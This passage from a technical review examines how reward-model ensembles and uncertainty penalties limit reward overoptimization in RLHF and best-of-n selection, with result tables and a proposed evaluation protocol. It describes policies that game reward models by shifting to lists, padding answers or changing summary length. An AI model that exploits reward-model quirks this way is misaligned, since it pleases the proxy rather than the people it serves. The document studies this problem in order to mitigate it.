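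In reinforcement learning, the lowest value and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not stop it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped it without a notable loss of gold reward. A KL penalty by itself needed a weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimization, which reduced performance considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that held-out accuracy did not reveal how differently reward models choose among responses. For each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models, using five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, those with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But on both summaries and assistant dialogue, two models from different pretraining runs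 picked different best-of-16 responses more than half the time.

For best-of-n on the summaries, a larger reward model preferred the selected response to the starting policy's response in these shares of cases:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models, same pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models, different pretraining runs | 90% |

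Subtracting the standard deviation of the five rewards usually made little difference. The plain mean was the best or close to the best in most comparisons, and the more cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller models on this task.

In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles from different pretraining runs, though it still occurred with those ensembles. As a judge, PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, detected more overoptimization than a large reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble.

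This may explain part of the difference from Coste and colleagues' results. Their gold model both labeled the training data and judged the policies, so any quirk the reward models learned from its labels counted as correct. Real preference data, by contrast, contain quirks that nobody wants the policy to learn.

### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues identified several such quirks. About 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50 percent of the model's responses were lists. Models trained for summary quality came to write summaries twice as long, and models trained for factual accuracy came to write short summaries that left out most of the numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem.

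Ensembles seem to represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move to a region where every ensemble member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the ensemble members' scores can reveal a shared error. Suppose every member gives response A a reward of 3 and response B a reward of 2. These scores fit a case where A is better, but also one where B is better and every member overrates A by the same amount. Only an outside source of truth can distinguish the two cases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching result for trained policies. Enlarging an ensemble removes independent errors, but the policy converges to the optimum for the members' shared, biased reward.

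Afrin and Shihab also bound the damage. If a prompt has $K$ candidate responses and the average reward's error has variance $v$, the expected overrating of the selected response, leaving aside any constant for the prompt, is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

The two five-model ensembles compared earlier had error variances of 0.36 and 0.84. With 1,000 candidates, the bound is 2.2 for the first and 3.4 for the second, even though the second ensemble's members disagree only a quarter as much. The bound holds only if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, so it would be misleadingly low in the example with a flaw worth 10 points.

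Their data on real models fit the theory, on a small scale. They estimate that the errors of four reward models averaged out only as well as those of 1.5 independent models would. In another test, a small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school maths problems, and five reward models selected among them using six different rules. Selecting by the mean reward found a correct solution for 12 problems (10.0 percent), while selecting by the lowest of the five rewards, or by the mean minus an uncertainty penalty, found one for 13 (10.8 percent). Using five models instead of one had a clearer effect, raising the share of problems solved by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

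The evidence on ensembles therefore favours averaging rewards more than subtracting a penalty for disagreement. One exception is Zhai and colleagues' work with adapters, where overoptimization stopped only after they added the penalty. Another is Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels.

### Selective error without a policy

Pan and colleagues propose to use interval widths in GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. Their method, UARM, treats the width as noise and multiplies each response's advantage (its distance from the group average, in standard units) by

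$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where the signal variance is what remains of the variance in the group's rewards after subtracting the average noise. This is the same shrinkage as in the formula $r/(1+s^2)$, applied around the group average. A response whose noise variance equals the signal variance keeps half its advantage.

The weight has no tuning parameter, so the units of uncertainty matter. For a normal distribution, Pan and colleagues' conversion makes the noise variance four times too large, because it divides the full width of the interval by a number meant for half the width.

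The method also solves only part of the problem it was designed for. In the paper's example, a concise, helpful answer gets a reward of 8 and a padded one gets 20, which raises the average of four responses to 9. The weight can shrink the padded answer's advantage almost to zero, but the average still includes the 20. The helpful answer therefore remains below average, and the policy still learns to avoid it.

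To test the uncertainty, they kept the half of each test set with the lowest uncertainty and measured the error of the predicted rewards. The table gives the mean squared error:

| Dataset | Random half | Deep ensemble | Best other method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

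UARM has the lowest error on all three, but its lead over the next method is narrow on two of them, and each method is tested on its own predictions.

According to its abstract, UARM also reduces reward hacking and improves alignment. But the experiments section covers only the offline tests, and the paper leaves broader evaluation of policies to future work. The published results are therefore evidence about withholding judgments but not about optimization.

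### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

The most direct evidence on penalized selection comes from Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses to school maths problems. Its error on a new response serves as the uncertainty score, because the network reproduces familiar responses better than unfamiliar ones. They then drew up to 512 responses per prompt from Llama 3.2 3B and selected by reward, by low uncertainty, or by both. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

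| Problems | Reward only | Uncertainty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty clearly limited overoptimization. On the two harder sets, though, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best. Since the uncertainty score alone selected better responses there than the reward it was supposed to correct, it must itself be measuring quality. In a plausible example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model favoured a long, wrong solution that lacked the required answer format, and the uncertainty score marked it as unusual.

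In the normal model above, this amounts to a correlation between uncertainty and the true reward. If that correlation is −0.5 and the uncertainty is unrelated to the reward model's error, the best penalty still raises the selection score's correlation with the true reward from 0.71 to 0.76. So a penalty that works doesn't prove that the uncertainty tracks error. Testers should report the uncertainty's correlation with both the gold reward and the gap, because a penalty that works by favoring familiar answers will stop helping on tasks where the best answer is unusual.

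The penalty weight mattered less than the normal model might suggest. On GSM8K, with both scores in standard units, accuracy at n = 512 was 71.2 percent without uncertainty. It rose to 76.0 percent when uncertainty had 40 percent of the weight, and was between 80 and 81 percent when uncertainty had 60 or 80 percent of the weight.

Indirect metrics can also be a poor guide for choosing uncertainty methods. In the experiments, larger networks reproduced the reward model's features about twice as accurately as small ones, but selection with them was slightly worse (78.4 to 80.2 percent at the largest n, compared with 81.3 to 82.2). The larger networks probably reproduced unfamiliar responses well too, so reproduction error no longer distinguished those responses from familiar ones.

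### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to correlate uncertainty metrics with policy improvement across many uncertainty methods. *RewardUQ* leaves out policy training, Xu and colleagues tested a single uncertainty score, and Zhang and colleagues changed the reward along with the penalty. Claims that a better ECE, AUROC or ranking score will lead to a better policy are therefore still guesses, even when they are reasonable.

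Best-of-n would make the study fairly cheap, because it needs no training:

1. Fix one reward model, and draw 1,000 responses to each of several hundred prompts.
2. Get gold rewards from a source that shares as little as possible with the reward model, such as a programmatic check.
3. Compute 20 or so uncertainty scores for the same responses. For each one, tune the penalty weight on half of the prompts.
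4. On the other half, measure the gold reward of the selected response at several values of n, along with every candidate metric.
5. Correlate each metric with the gain in gold reward across the uncertainty scores.

With 20 scores, a correlation of 0.7 would have a confidence interval from about 0.37 to 0.87, or wider if many of the scores were variants of the same method. Twenty scores are therefore enough to tell a useful metric from a useless one, but not to rank two good ones. A developer who only wants to choose a penalty for one system can stop after step 4 and use the gold reward of the selected responses directly.

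### Choosing a metric for each use

Until someone runs such a study, the choice has to rest on what each use of uncertainty does with the score.

| Use of uncertainty | Metric that fits | Responses to test on | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in best-of-n | Gold reward of the selected response, with and without the penalty; signed gap against uncertainty among the top-scoring responses to each prompt | Full sets of n responses per prompt, at the n in use | Small n contains too few of the rare, large errors |
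| Penalty in reinforcement learning | The same correlation, within prompts and within training steps | Several responses per prompt, saved at several stages of training against this reward model | Uncertainty and error both rise during training, which inflates pooled correlations |
| Signal to stop training | Average uncertainty against average gap over training steps | Responses saved throughout several training runs | Anything that grows with training appears to work |
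| Withholding judgments | Selective risk at the planned coverage, with an upper bound | Pairs like those the system will judge | The error rate or the mix of pairs changes after the test |
| Referral to a better judge | Accuracy after referral, at a fixed cost | Pairs that both the model and the judge have scored | The judge fails on the same pairs |
| Comparing two scores for the same choices | Error-detection AUROC, by category | Pairs with reliable labels and a few hundred errors | Pooling easy and hard prompts rewards scores that only detect difficulty |
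| Using preference probabilities as they stand | ECE with a Brier score or log loss | Pairs labeled in the same way as the training data | A constant confidence can have an ECE of 0 |
| Choosing comparisons to label | Accuracy of the retrained reward model, compared with random choice | The pool of unlabeled pairs, and a separate test set | High uncertainty may reflect disagreement among people, which more labels won't remove |
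| Treating close rewards as ties | Share of equally good pairs tied, and share of unequal pairs still separated | Prompts with several equally good responses and some worse ones | Benchmarks with one right answer contain no ties |
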